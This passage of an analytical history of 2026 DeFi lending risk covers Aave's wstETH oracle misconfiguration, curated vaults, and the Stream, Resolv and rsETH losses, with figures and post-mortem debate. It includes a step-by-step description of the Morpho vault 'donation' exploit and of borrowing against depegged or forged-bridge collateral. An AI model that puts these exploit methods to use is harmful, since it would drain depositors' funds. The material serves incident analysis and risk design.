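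LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) reports that Aave's wstETH price fell from $2,534.76 one block before the update to $2,462.77 immediately after it, while WETH stayed at $2,062.71. The fall of $71.99 is 2.84% of the correct price, or 2.92% of the false one. The 2.85% that Chaos Labs reported is therefore measured against the correct price, which is also the right base for health factors. A loan became liquidatable if its health factor had been below about 1.029, because the update multiplied health factors by 0.9716.

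Suppose a looper held 100 wstETH, worth 122.88 ETH, against a debt of 114.45 WETH, with a liquidation threshold of 95%. The health factor was 122.88 × 0.95 / 114.45, or 1.02. At the false price, the collateral was worth 119.39 ETH and the health factor fell to 0.991. A liquidator could repay half the debt, 57.2 WETH, and collect 48.4 wstETH, which at the false price equaled the repayment plus a 1% bonus. At the correct price, those tokens were worth 59.5 ETH. The looper lost about 2.3 ETH, or 27% of the 8.43 ETH of their own money in the position, although the market had not moved.

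### What borrowers lost and who paid

The first liquidations happened in the same block as the update. Within two minutes, liquidators had carried out 47 liquidations, 20 on Aave's main Ethereum market and 27 on Prime, which uses the same wstETH price. Chaos Labs counted 34 accounts and about 10,938 wstETH. The 47 liquidations are consistent with 34 accounts because an account can be liquidated more than once.

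Liquidators repaid about $26.6 million of debt and took collateral worth about $27.6 million at the correct price, so borrowers lost roughly $1 million. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) put the accounts' combined loss at $26 million, but this ignores the debts that liquidators repaid for them. LlamaRisk put the damage at $1.03 million, with $760,806 from the false price and $266,989 from liquidation bonuses.

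TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed that Aave repay the full loss and listed the amounts in ETH:

| Item | ETH |
|---|---|
| Loss from the false price | 382.76 |
| Liquidation bonuses | 129.72 |
| Goodwill allowance | 1.00 |
| Refund from a block builder | −141.60 |
| Aave's own share of the bonuses | −13.32 |
| Later return from a searcher | −41.62 |
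| Net cost to the DAO | 316.94 |

The first two lines total 512 ETH, or about $1.06 million at the day's price, which is close to LlamaRisk's figure. Chaos Labs estimated that liquidators gained 499 ETH, which is lower mainly because it appears to leave out the 13 ETH that went to Aave. The DAO's net cost was about $650,000.

The refund of 141.60 ETH came from a payment by a searcher, someone whose bots look for profit in pending transactions. Chainlink's automation service had sent the update as an ordinary public transaction, so the searcher could see it before it took effect. The searcher placed a liquidation directly behind it and paid the block's builder for that position. By default, the auction system they used returns 90% of such a payment to the sender of the original transaction, in this case Chainlink, which promised to pass the money on to Aave. The searcher's software had apparently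 worked out what the update would do to wstETH loans before Aave applied it, a check that neither Chaos Labs nor Aave's contracts had made.

Chaos Labs paused the oracle's updates by 13:13 UTC and cut the wstETH borrow cap to 1 in both markets. At 15:53, 4 hours and 8 minutes after the error began, Chaos Labs and BGD Labs used the manual steward to restore the correct price. Moonwell had no similarly quick way to correct a price, but the speed made little difference at Aave because liquidators had finished within two minutes.

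Aave had no bad debt because the pricing error was smaller than the margin in its loans. Borrowers on the main market could owe at most 95% of their collateral's true value, so the collateral still covered the debts when it was priced 2.84% too low. Moonwell's price was 99.9% too low, far more than such a margin could absorb.

The borrow cap took longer to restore than the price. Under the manual limits, a cap can change by up to 100% every three days, so it can be cut from 180,000 to 1 in one step but can only double with each increase. Returning to 180,000 would have taken 18 steps over seven weeks. In ACI and Chaos Labs' *[Direct to AIP] Re-enable wstETH Borrow Caps on Ethereum Core and Prime* (2026), the two groups instead asked token holders on March 14 to vote to restore the caps.

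Forum members agreed that the borrowers should get their money back, but one delegate objected to the DAO paying for a contractor's mistake. He wanted Chaos Labs to repay the treasury, directly or through deductions from its fee. The net cost was a little over a fifth of the $3 million that Aave paid the firm each year. Chaos Labs replied that the treasury would cover whatever the recoveries did not, and offered no contribution. Gauntlet's old contract, despite its limits, had set aside part of the fee for such a case.

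### Two explanations

In its post-mortem on Aave's forum, Chaos Labs called the incident a "configuration misalignment" between on-chain constraints and denied that CAPO or its own oracle had a design flaw. LlamaRisk disagreed about the oracle, pointing out that the 3% limit was a fixed, public property of the contract and that Chaos Labs' software was responsible for producing updates that worked within it.

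When forum members pressed Chaos Labs on this, it accepted responsibility as the oracle's operator. It now described "an integration gap" between its software and the contracts. It maintained that the error was a narrow edge case, since wstETH's ratio normally rises by only 0.06–0.08% a week and a 6.1% jump could arise only from a snapshot that nobody had renewed for over a year.

That is true of later updates, but the first one was bound to start from an old snapshot. Chaos Labs had proposed the oracle because the snapshots were old. The firm also cited thousands of earlier parameter updates that had caused no trouble. Those updates changed caps, interest rates and Pendle settings, so they didn't test whether the software could keep a ratio and a timestamp consistent.

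LlamaRisk could not confirm the cause without access to Chaos Labs' code, but the proposal that activated the agent showed that the ratio was limited and the time was not. LlamaRisk, which had reviewed the original plan, could have found the problem by putting the most recent permitted time and the largest permitted ratio into the CAPO formula.

Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, said that the affected positions were already close to their liquidation thresholds, according to Rekt's *Aave*. This was true, but Aave's rules allow such positions and loopers depend on them. LlamaRisk found that every liquidated account had a health factor above 1 in the block before the update. Rekt also relays a report that the software had produced a similar mismatch about a month earlier, which had no effect because the agent was not yet connected. If the report is accurate, a routine comparison of the test output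 with the live ratio would have revealed the error before anyone lost money.

### Checking the result before it takes effect

LlamaRisk's main proposal was to test every automatic update on a copy of the blockchain first. A CAPO update would pass only if the new cap was above the current ratio. On March 10 the test would have blocked the update, because the new cap would have been 1.1939 and the ratio was 1.2288. Chaos Labs promised an equivalent check in its own software, with an extra margin for expected growth.

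The same test would have worked at Moonwell, where the proposal was public for days before it took effect. Anyone could have run it on a copy of the Base network and read the new cbETH price. Moonwell's reviewers examined the code, but neither they nor the voters compared the resulting price with the market before approving the change, though they had plenty of time. Aave's contracts, which had almost no time, checked the size of the step but also approved the change without comparing the resulting price with the market.

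A test that rejected price changes of more than 5% would have caught Moonwell's error but missed Aave's. However, neither update should have changed the price at all. Moonwell was switching to a new wrapper for the same feed, and Aave was renewing a limit that was not supposed to be in force. A test that compares the price before and after such an update could therefore reject a change as small as 0.1%.

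Some forum members suggested a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations if CAPO pushed a price down unexpectedly. Chaos Labs objected that the cap has to be able to fall below the reported ratio to reject a manipulated one. This is a good argument against pausing whenever the cap takes effect, but a weaker one against refusing a new snapshot that would put the cap into effect, because the old cap would remain in place during an attack. Chaos Labs said it was discussing further on-chain safeguards with BGD Labs. Until Aave added such a safeguard, the promised check would run only on Chaos Labs' own servers.

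Chaos Labs also planned to change how it chose the snapshot time. When the ratio couldn't reach its target in one step, the software would pick an older time that still produced the intended cap. For example, with a ratio of 1.1919, a snapshot time about four months old would have given a cap of about 1.230. If reaching the target would take too many steps, people would set the values by hand.

LlamaRisk's second proposal was to work out, before approving any agent, what would happen if it made the most extreme update its limits allow. For CAPO, the result could have been worse than what happened on March 10. As far as the published limits show, an update could have left the ratio at 1.1572 and moved only the timestamp to March 3. The cap would then have been about 1.159, and Aave would have undervalued wstETH by 5.7%, enough to liquidate an ordinary tenfold loop with a health factor of 1.055.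 This analysis doesn't require access to a risk firm's private code, and LlamaRisk wanted to repeat it for every agent already running. It also asked to review Chaos Labs' tests in private, so the firm would not have to publish its methods.

The third proposal was to make LlamaRisk a second signer on the manual steward in place of BGD Labs, which had announced in February that it would leave Aave. A second signature would not have stopped the March update, because automatic updates needed no signatures. LlamaRisk therefore also called for a mandatory review before automatic updates took effect, and for a pause on new risk oracles in the meantime. It had a commercial interest in both demands, as it did in the slope2 dispute. But the usual objection, that a review slows down urgent changes, hardly applies to CAPO. The wstETH snapshot had gone unrenewed for over a year, and waiting another day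 for someone to check the new one would have done Aave almost no harm.

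## 2024 to March 2026: Private vault curators and automatic allocation

Aave's automatic systems changed settings in markets that token holders still controlled. After Gauntlet quit Aave in 2024, it worked under a different arrangement, in which depositors let a private firm choose the markets and nobody votes. Its main venue was Morpho, a lending protocol where anyone can create a market. The creator picks one token to lend, one to accept as collateral, a price oracle, an interest-rate model and a liquidation threshold, and nobody can change them afterwards. Each market is isolated, so bad debt in one falls only on those who lent there.

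Most depositors put money into a vault instead of picking markets themselves. A firm called a curator decides which markets the vault may lend to and caps how much it can lend to each. Unlike a Risk Steward at Aave, a curator who thinks a market's threshold is too high can't lower it. The curator can only move the vault's money elsewhere, and only if some of the money in the market hasn't been borrowed. Euler and Silo, two other protocols, also let curators run vaults that lend to isolated markets.

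### Fees and checks

*A Systematization of Knowledge on DeFi Vaults* (Mancino and Pennella, 2026) describes two other roles. An allocator, which can be a program, divides the vault's money among the approved markets. A guardian, where a vault has one, can halt a strategy but can't withdraw funds.

Curators usually earn a share of the interest. Mancino and Pennella put typical performance fees at 5–20% of gains, and Morpho allows up to 50%. According to Morpho's *Resolv USDC*, Gauntlet's vault of that name held about $52 million in March 2025 and earned 6.64% a year. Gauntlet took a tenth of those earnings, about $345,000 a year at that size. About 55% of the vault's money was in a single market that lent against USR, a dollar token issued by the company Resolv.

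Before a vault can lend to a new market, a timelock gives depositors time to leave if they disagree. Morpho's *Security Considerations for Vault Curators* recommends three days. Curators can cut a market's lending cap to zero without waiting.

Leaving is possible only while there is cash to pay out. Li and Xu (2026), in *When the Peg Breaks*, a study of tokens that lost their fixed value, give the loss for depositors who stay behind:

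loss per dollar = bad debt / (deposits − cash paid to those who left)

In a $100 million vault with $5 million of bad debt and $40 million in cash, the average loss is 5%. If the first depositors to leave withdraw all $40 million without a loss, the remaining $60 million bears the whole loss, or 8.3%. So every depositor has a reason to withdraw at the first rumor of bad debt. Morpho's *Bad Debt* explains that its newer vaults lower the share price once a loss is realized, but they still count a bad loan at full value until liquidators have seized all the collateral.

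Mancino and Pennella list four ways of holding a curator to account: a public performance record, a deposit the curator forfeits for breaking rules, insurance, and compulsory disclosure. Each has a weakness. There is no standard way to measure performance, and it can be hard to tell poor judgment from bad luck. Few vaults require a meaningful deposit, and insurers struggle to price the risk.

### A few firms with overlapping positions

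Zbandut and Goldstein (2025), in *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit*, measured this business from October 2024 to November 2025 with blockchain data on six lending systems and eight large curators. Curated vaults held about $7.27 billion, roughly a fifth of what Aave held. Four firms managed almost two-thirds of the curated total: Gauntlet had 27.6%, Steakhouse 17.8%, MEV Capital 12.6% and K3 Capital 6.6%. The paper assigns the remaining 35.4% to the other four curators in the sample, but their average share would then be larger than K3's, so the figure probably includes many smaller firms too.

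Zbandut and Goldstein measured the overlap between two curators by dividing the money both had in the same pools by the smaller curator's total. If a curator with $400 million has $100 million in pools that a larger rival also uses, the overlap is 25%. They counted any overlap of 15% or more as a link. The best-connected curators were B Protocol and Block Analitica, both mid-sized firms.

Overlap matters even though the markets are isolated, because a vault that can't withdraw from a failed market pays its depositors from healthy ones, which drains them and raises rates for borrowers there. Zbandut and Goldstein also found that curators' balances tended to fall together, with a correlation of 0.80 between Gauntlet and Block Analitica. But those balances depend on token prices, so two curators holding ether would both show a drop whenever its price fell, even if no depositor left. The overlap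 figures also describe whole firms, which may run both cautious and aggressive vaults.

The study's main measure of risk is the share of money in volatile tokens. By that measure Steakhouse was the most cautious, at under 20%, while Gauntlet and Re7 Labs mostly ranged from 55% to 80%. The measure misses the danger that caused the largest losses, because a vault lending USDC against a dollar token looks safe whatever backs the token.

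### Stream Finance, November 2025

Stream Finance issued xUSD, a yield-bearing dollar token. In early November 2025 it emerged that an outside fund manager had lost $93 million of users' money. According to The Defiant's *DeFi's Curator Model Faces Scrutiny*, curators including MEV Capital and Re7 had been putting depositors' USDC into leveraged loops backed by xUSD. xUSD fell from a stated value of $1.266 to $0.06, while lending markets kept valuing it above its market price.

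Li and Xu put the total loss at $256.4 million. Holders of xUSD lost $25.6 million, and people who had lent other tokens against it lost $229.3 million. Of the lenders' loss, $161.1 million was in Euler vaults and Silo markets and $67.8 million was on Morpho. An earlier study by Wen and Chen found only $7.6 million of exposure. It covered only the Morpho and Euler markets that accepted the failed tokens directly, and left out most of the networks and wrapped versions of the tokens that held the money.

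Zbandut and Goldstein found that Silo and Euler had the highest average utilization of the six systems, at 97% and 84%, compared with 58–67% at Aave and Morpho. Silo and Euler also earned more in fees, at 8.1% and 6.2% a year against 3.2–4.1%. Zbandut and Goldstein attribute this to isolation, which let curators set looser limits without endangering anyone else. The high utilization also left little cash for depositors who wanted to withdraw.

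On the Plume network, a single address linked to Stream borrowed $32 million against xUSD that it had newly minted. Hourly borrowing peaked 258 hours, almost eleven days, before the price fell. A vault using market prices instead of hard-coded ones would also have made this loan, because xUSD was still trading normally. A limit on how much the vault could lend against one issuer's token would have reduced the loss.

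The debt in that market has since grown to $1.12 billion on paper, of which $1.05 billion is interest at emergency rates that nobody will pay. Li and Xu exclude this "phantom interest" from losses because the amount that left the market was fixed on the day of the loan. They report that Stream's victims had received no compensation.

### Resolv, March 22, 2026

Resolv's contract created new USR when a single signing key approved it, without checking the number of tokens against the money deposited. At about 02:21 UTC on March 22, 2026, an attacker who had gained control of the key paid in 100,000 USDC and received 50 million USR. The attacker soon created another 30 million. About 102 million USR existed before the attack, according to OAK Research's *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026). The attacker sold the new tokens, and within 17 minutes USR traded at $0.025 on the Curve exchange. Resolv took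 about three hours to pause its contracts, partly because a pause needed four signatures.

Morpho's USR markets still valued the token at $1. With a threshold of 91.5%, anyone could buy USR for $0.30, deposit it and borrow up to $0.915 without repaying. But there was little to borrow. Chaos Labs' *DeFi's Contagion Loop* reports less than $5,000 of USDC in the main market, which accepted wstUSR, a wrapped version of USR. By the next day, lenders had $6.2 million in that market, all of it on loan.

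The interest-rate model helps explain why more money came. Li and Xu describe how Morpho's standard model aims for 90% utilization and charges four times the target rate at 100%, so a 4% rate at target jumps to 16% as soon as borrowers empty the market. If utilization stays at 100%, the rate doubles about every five days until it reaches 800% a year. Software that compares yields therefore ranks an empty market as the best place to lend. Robdog, of Cork Protocol, which sells protection against this kind of failure, wrote that automated vaults had poured in USDC to chase yields that the exploit had created.

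Morpho also has a contract, the Public Allocator, that lets anyone move a vault's money into a market that is short of cash, within limits the curator has set in advance. Normally, this saves borrowers from waiting for a curator to act. But on March 22, a trader could use it to call in USDC and borrow it against worthless collateral in the same transaction. The contract follows fixed rules that enforce the curator's limits but don't check whether the collateral still has value.

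### The allocator or outside deposits?

Early reports attributed the whole loss to the allocator. On March 23, *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) attributed about $6.2 million to it. OAK Research at first said the same, but the next day, with help from the curator 9Summits, it corrected its account to describe a different method, which Morpho calls a donation.

Morpho lets anyone deposit into a market on someone else's behalf, including on behalf of a vault. Vault caps limit only what the curator and allocator do, so a vault with a cap of zero can still receive such a deposit. The attack works as follows:

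1. A vault holds $10 million. The attacker borrows $90 million for the length of one transaction and deposits it, which gives the attacker 90% of the vault.
2. The attacker deposits another $1 million of borrowed money into the broken USR market on the vault's behalf. On paper the vault is now worth $101 million, and the attacker's share $90.9 million.
3. The attacker buys about 1.09 million USR at $0.30, for $328,000, and borrows the $1 million back against it.
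4. The attacker withdraws $90.9 million, repays everything and keeps about $572,000.

The other depositors are left with $9.1 million in good assets and a $1 million loan backed by $328,000 of USR, and their loss equals the attacker's gain.

Rekt's *Resolv Labs* combines the two explanations. It reports that Gauntlet's automatic allocations flowed into the wstUSR market for about 90 minutes from 02:41 UTC, and that borrowers took the money as it arrived. The donations came later, after curators had cut their caps to zero. The only donations with a published time are 32 transactions against 9Summits' vault at 12:33 UTC.

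The allocator probably supplied most of the money, though nobody has published an exact split between it and the donations. Li and Xu found that all the borrowing in the main markets came after USR fell below the threshold at 02:35 UTC, and that the busiest hour was around then, long before the documented donations. 9Summits also lost only $41,000 in total, while Gauntlet's vaults accounted for 96% of the $6.2 million. Some of Gauntlet's loss could have come from donations.

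Across all networks and protocols, Li and Xu count $9.07 million borrowed against Resolv's tokens. About 93% of that money was not in those markets the day before. They calculate that the allocator could have brought in another $34.2 million under the curators' limits, so the limits did not stop the outflow early. The amount available in the vaults, how quickly curators acted and the supply of willing borrowers mattered more.

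### How the curators responded

The exposures in this table are Chaos Labs' estimates for Ethereum vaults on the afternoon of March 23. The response times come from OAK Research, Rekt and *Resolv USR Exploit* (2026), an anonymous analysis.

| Curator | Response on March 22 (UTC) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Allocations ran from 02:41 for about 90 minutes | $6.05 million |
| Re7 Labs | Alert at 02:46, caps at zero by 03:02 | $428,000 |
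| kpk | Blocked new allocations on detecting the risk, time not published | $222,000 |
| 9Summits | Intervened at 03:00 | $41,000 |

Gauntlet was the slowest of the four and lost the most, though it was also by far the largest. It said that "a few high-yield vaults had limited exposure." According to MEXC, the firm D2 Finance responded with blockchain data showing $4.95 million from USDC Core, Gauntlet's flagship vault, in the wstUSR market. The exposure was limited relative to all the money Gauntlet managed, but it was not confined to high-yield vaults.

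In DL News' *Onchain asset manager kpk declares ‘zero loss to depositors‘ after $23m Resolv*, kpk said its controls had worked and that it had recovered all its Ethereum funds. It probably also benefited because its vaults had lent against RLP, Resolv's riskier token, which fell less than USR. In the largest RLP market, $13.3 million of collateral backed $2.4 million of loans.

Some curators had cut their caps to zero, but according to Morpho's guide this does not stop donations. A curator has to empty the queue that accepts new deposits and then remove the broken market from the vault. If borrowers have emptied the market, removal has to wait out the timelock. This delay protects depositors from reckless curators, but it also kept careful ones from stopping the donations right away. EtherWorld's *Resolv Moves to Recovery Mode After Exploit Fallout* reports that on March 31, nine days after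 the attack, Gauntlet announced it had removed markets with $7.6 million and $4.3 million attached from two vaults. Morpho's newer vaults are not exposed to such donations if they lend to markets directly.

Some depositors got money back. The Defiant's *Re7 Labs Opens $223K USDC Compensation Pool for USR Exploit Victims* also reports a payout of 4.37 million USDC from Gauntlet. Resolv redeemed USR at $1 for people who had held it before the attack and at $0.50 for those who acquired it later.

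### Fixed prices and market prices

As with USDe at Aave, a fixed price protects borrowers from small dips, but once the market price falls below the threshold times the fixed price, borrowing and never repaying becomes profitable. Li and Xu's formula for what lenders lose is

loss = amount borrowed × (1 − recovery price / (threshold × fixed price))

With a threshold of 91.5% and a token that eventually recovers to $0.50, lenders lose about 45 cents of each dollar borrowed this way. The amount borrowed can't exceed the cash available or the market's cap on collateral. Morpho's markets have no collateral cap, so cash was the only limit, and the allocator kept adding more.

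Li and Xu compare the $8.55 million that depositors lost on loans backed by Resolv's tokens with what happened at Aave in March 2023. USDC fell to about $0.88, Aave's oracle followed the market price down, and liquidators sold borrowers' collateral at the low price. Aave's bad debt was only about $300,000. They conclude that neither rule prevents losses and that the choice between them determines who bears the losses.

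The two cases differ too much to settle the question by comparing the amounts. USDC's reserves were intact and its price recovered. If Aave had used a fixed price and a threshold below 88%, it would have liquidated nobody for holding USDC and its lenders would have lost nothing. Following the market price therefore hurt borrowers for little benefit. USR lost its backing, and almost all the borrowing against it came after its price had fallen. A market price would have prevented most of the lenders' loss, because nobody could have borrowed $0.915 against a token worth $0.30.

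So a fixed price suits a token that is sure to recover, but the curator has to know in advance which tokens will recover. Li and Xu found 15 episodes over three years in which lending markets kept valuing a falling token above its market price. Losses totaled $686.8 million, and 66% fell on lenders, most of whom had never held the token.

### Does competition discipline curators?

Curators' defenders argue that depositors can compare track records and move their money at any time, which no Aave depositor could do with a risk firm. Some evidence supports this. After Stream collapsed, Gauntlet reported that its vaults had taken no bad debt and that deposits in one had grown 35% between November 2 and 12 (*Market Report*, 2025). Steakhouse held the fewest volatile tokens, kept under 3% of the fees its vaults generated and had no money in USR. It was also the second-largest curator, so depositors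 had rewarded at least one cautious firm.

But the record that attracted money to Gauntlet in November did not predict what happened in March. MEV Capital's history also weakens this defense. In January 2025, it was valuing USD0++, a token from the company Usual, at a fixed $1 when Usual cut the early redemption price. The Defiant reports that a co-founder of Usual had a stake in MEV Capital. The token fell to $0.909, just under the highest threshold of 91.5%, and trading costs used up most of the gap, so lenders lost only $394. Lenders to the affected markets withdrew $401.8 million. MEV Capital was nevertheless the third-largest curator by November 2025, with exposure to Stream.

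Depositors can also withdraw from vaults that had no exposure to a failed asset. When the dollar token msUSD failed in June 2026, deposits in one manager's vaults fell 65% in ten days, although only one of the vaults had lent against it.

The stronger objection is that performance fees can reward curators for taking bad risks. Suppose a market pays 2 percentage points more than a safe one but has a 3% chance each year of losing everything. For a vault with $10 million in it, the extra interest is $200,000 a year and the expected loss is $300,000. A curator with a 10% performance fee earns another $20,000 in every good year and owes nothing in the bad one, though it loses future business. Depositors who compare vaults by yield will see only the extra 2 points until the loss occurs.

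Zbandut and Goldstein's data only partly support this argument. Re7, which held mostly volatile tokens, kept about 16% of the fees its vaults generated, the most of any curator, while the cautious Steakhouse kept the least. But Yearn, which held more than half its money in volatile tokens, also kept under 3%. They add that curators may share their fees with distributors in private deals, so the figures are upper limits on what a curator earns.

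Much of the public criticism came from competitors. Chaos Labs accused curators of automating the pursuit of yield while leaving risk control to people, and promoted its own automated monitoring and vault allocation in the same article. Chaos Labs' oracle had caused the wrongful liquidations at Aave twelve days before the Resolv attack. Marc Zeller, who said that curators did no real curation, worked for the DAO of Aave, Morpho's larger rival. Li and Xu's data nevertheless support the critics' central claim about Resolv, confirming that most of the money borrowed had arrived after the attack began.

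Depositors could have seen part of the danger beforehand. Li and Xu calculated that the caps on Gauntlet's USDC Frontier vault, which held $118.9 million just before the attack, allowed up to $25 million (21%) in markets that valued USR at a fixed price. The vault lost only 1.4%. Zbandut and Goldstein had proposed that vaults publish such exposure, along with the typical time a curator takes to change limits after a market shock. The public learned the response times for March 22 only because some curators and their critics published them. At the end of August 2026, seven lending protocols still valued pegged tokens at a fixed rate. Li and Xu estimate that lenders in such markets would lose up to $1.05 billion if wstETH fell to half its normal value.

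## April to December 2026: Aave loses its risk firm and rebuilds the system

Chaos Labs resigned as Aave's risk manager on April 6, 2026, four weeks after its oracle caused the wrongful wstETH liquidations. It had calculated the numbers for Aave's automatic updates on its own servers, so the updates, which had totaled 242 in February, stopped when it left. Twelve days after the resignation, an attacker borrowed about $190 million on Aave against tokens that had lost their backing.

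### Why Chaos Labs resigned

In its resignation post, Chaos Labs complained that it was the last technical contributor remaining from the group that had built and run Aave V3. ACI had announced in early March that it was winding down, and BGD Labs left on April 1, according to yyctrader in *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment and Inadequate Funding*. Together the three groups had handled every manual settings change. According to *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, ACI noticed when a setting could change, Chaos Labs recommended the new value, and BGD Labs checked the transaction.

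Aave V4 was another reason Chaos Labs left. V4 is new code with a different structure, in which separate markets, called spokes, draw on shared pools of money, called hubs. Chaos Labs had built its risk oracles for V3 and would have had to rebuild them while still running V3 for months or years. The firm also worried about legal liability, because no law or regulator had settled what a risk manager owes users when a protocol fails.

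Money was another issue. Chaos Labs received $3 million a year, about 2% of Aave's 2025 revenue of $142 million, and said it had lost money on the work for three years. It put the minimum budget for V3, V4 and its meetings with institutional clients at $8 million, or 5.6% of revenue, and said banks spend 6–10% on compliance and risk. The 2% figure leaves out LlamaRisk's fee, so Aave was spending somewhat more than that on risk. A forum member also pointed out that Chaos Labs had promised in August 2023 not to ask for more money, however many deployments Aave added. Chaos Labs later did ask, and token holders raised its fee from $2 million to $3 million in 2025, but the promise suggests that the firm had underpriced its work.

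Stani Kulechov, Aave's founder, gave a different account in Aave Labs' reply, *Chaos Labs Is Leaving Aave*. He said he had supported roughly doubling the budget, to $5 million by Chaos Labs' account. But he had refused to make Chaos Labs the only risk provider, to make its vaults the exclusive default in Aave's deals with other businesses, or to guarantee its price oracles a role in new deployments. According to yyctrader, Kulechov also said that the vaults had not yet been audited and that Chaos Labs had already begun ending its agreements with other protocols.

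Chaos Labs' post does not mention the three requests. If Kulechov's account is accurate, the requests fit the firm's complaint about money, since income from vaults and price feeds could have covered risk work that ran at a loss. Granting them would also have created a conflict of interest, because a firm that sets Aave's borrowing limits and earns fees from vaults that lend on Aave gains when the limits are loose. That conflict alone gave Aave Labs good reason to refuse, and one forum member argued that no large bank would let its risk manager run a profit-making business.

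Kulechov also defended having two risk firms as more resilient than one. The resignation left Aave with LlamaRisk alone.

### What stopped

Chaos Labs proposed a 30-day handover, but its risk oracles were to shut down immediately. LlamaRisk found that the oracles had published nothing since April 8.

The DAO kept the contracts on the blockchain, but they had no new values to apply, so every setting stayed the same until a person changed it.

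The effect depended on the setting. Once a cap fills up, Aave can't accept more deposits until somebody raises it, and LlamaRisk's first change was to raise a full or nearly full cap on a Pendle principal token (PT). PTs needed the most attention because the discount rate in their pricing formula no longer followed the market. If market rates rose, Aave would overvalue PTs. The CAPO price caps also relied again on snapshots that somebody had to renew.

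Changing settings by hand required new signers, so Chaos Labs and BGD Labs transferred their keys on 17 networks to LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, which must both sign each change. By April 19 the two firms were changing interest rates in an emergency, so this part of the handover took less than two weeks.

LlamaRisk took over with its own methods. It did not receive Chaos Labs' models, which it called a "closed-source black box". It could not have continued the slope2 rule exactly, because the rule's constants were never public.

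A forum member asked what would happen if the two signers disagreed. LlamaRisk replied that the roles were the same as before, with one firm recommending and another checking the transaction. Either signer can block a change. But the earlier arrangement also had an outside critic, LlamaRisk, which had published the slope2 retrospective and the wstETH post-mortem. Now LlamaRisk wrote the recommendations, and no second risk firm was paid to critique them.

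### The rsETH loss

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a liquid restaking token that represents staked ether that also secures other services in return for extra yield. Holders can move rsETH to other blockchains through a bridge built on LayerZero, a messaging system. The bridge locks rsETH in a contract on Ethereum and creates the same number of copies on the other chain. When someone destroys copies, a message goes back to Ethereum and the contract releases the originals.

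On April 18 at 17:35 UTC, someone sent a forged message of this kind. Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) explains that the route needed approval from only one verifier, which approved the message although nobody had destroyed any copies. The contract released 116,500 rsETH, leaving 223. A second forged message, for another 40,000, failed because Kelp had frozen the receiving address.

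The attacker deposited 53,400 rsETH on Aave's main Ethereum market and 36,167 on Arbitrum, then borrowed 82,650 WETH and 821 wstETH, together worth $193 million. Aave accepted the collateral as genuine, and on Ethereum it was. The theft had left the copies of rsETH on other chains without full backing. Holders there had claims on 152,577 rsETH, but two days later the bridge contract held only 40,373.

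The supply cap on the main market was 530,000 rsETH, about 84% of all rsETH in existence before the theft. Li and Xu report that 6.1% of the cap, or about 32,000 tokens, was unused, and that the attacker's deposits filled it at 17:50, fifteen minutes after the theft. The unused portion was probably larger by then, since the attacker deposited 53,400 tokens. Li and Xu credit the cap with stopping the outflow. It did so on the main market, but the attacker could take the remaining tokens to Arbitrum, and only about 27,000 of the 116,500 stolen tokens never reached Aave. Those 27,000 would have supported at most another $62 million of loans at the main market's borrowing limit.

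At about 19:00, Aave's Guardian began freezing rsETH in all eleven markets that accepted it, which blocked new deposits and set its LTV to zero. By then the attacker had borrowed close to the limit on most positions. One deposit on Arbitrum still had room for about $11 million more, but either the freeze or a lack of WETH in the pool prevented that loan. The freeze probably did more to stop other people from borrowing against rsETH. The bridged copies had lost most of their backing, but Aave still valued them in full. Without the freeze, anyone could have bought them cheaply and borrowed against them, as two accounts had done with LUNA at Venus.

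The WETH pools on five networks were soon empty. At 14:30 the next day the new signers cut the maximum borrowing rate on four smaller networks to 3%, and on April 20 they cut the rate on the main market. The Guardian also froze WETH to stop people from using their stuck deposits to drain the stablecoin pools. In *rsETH incident* (2026), a thread on Aave's forum, one depositor wrote that selling receipt tokens on the open market had cost 50% or more the day before. The depositor then sold patiently and got within $20 per ether of full value.

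### Who would pay

The size of Aave's loss depended on how Kelp shared out its own. If it spread the shortfall over every rsETH token, each would lose about 15% of its value. If it charged only the holders of bridged copies, they would lose almost 74%, and rsETH on Ethereum would keep its full value. The service providers estimated the bad debt in both cases:

| | Shortfall spread over all rsETH | Shortfall on bridged copies only |
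|---|---|---|
| Bad debt on Aave | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Share of the main Ethereum WETH pool lost | 1.54% | None |
| Share of the Arbitrum WETH pool lost | 3.11% | 26.67% |
| Share of the Mantle WETH pool lost | 9.54% | 71.45% |

Spreading the shortfall costs Aave less because each loan's margin absorbs part of it. A borrower with $100 of rsETH and $93 of debt leaves $8 of bad debt after a 15% fall and about $67 after a 74% fall.

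WETH depositors would have borne these losses, although many of them had never touched rsETH. Aave insures against such losses through Umbrella, where some depositors risk their stake in return for extra yield. If a pool has a deficit, Umbrella's contracts burn the stakes automatically. Its WETH module held about $54 million, but stakers had already started the 20-day withdrawal process for four-fifths of it.

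The service providers recommended pausing the module, which would have kept the money in place but also switched off the automatic burning and left the decision to a vote. Stakers objected that Aave's documentation had promised a system that needed no governance decisions. Their complaint was reasonable, since a pause would have changed the terms just when they were relying on the exit rules. But a pause would also have protected the depositors the module was supposed to insure.

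Other protocols then joined a recovery effort called DeFi United. Miller (2026), in *Aave's 25,000 ETH Contribution to Restore Kelp DAO's rsETH Backing*, reported that Aave's service providers proposed giving 25,000 ETH towards a gap of about 163,000 ETH. The 25,000 ETH was worth about $58 million at April 20 prices, nearly all the ether-related assets in the DAO's treasury. Mantle, the network with the most exposed pool, offered the DAO a loan for up to 36 months at Lido's staking yield plus 1%, according to Value The Markets' *Mantle Proposes ETH Credit Facility to Support Aave DAO Recovery*.

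Li and Xu report that Aave's governance lowered the reported price of rsETH and liquidated the attacker's loans, and that the seized tokens helped restore rsETH's backing. Holders of rsETH therefore had no lasting loss. Li and Xu assign the entire $195.3 million loss to depositors in Aave's pools, and the pools' deficit was still on the books in their November paper. By the summer the WETH pool had enough cash for depositors to withdraw again. The deficit would hurt them only if enough people withdrew at once, or if the DAO decided to write it off against deposits.

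### Who set the limits

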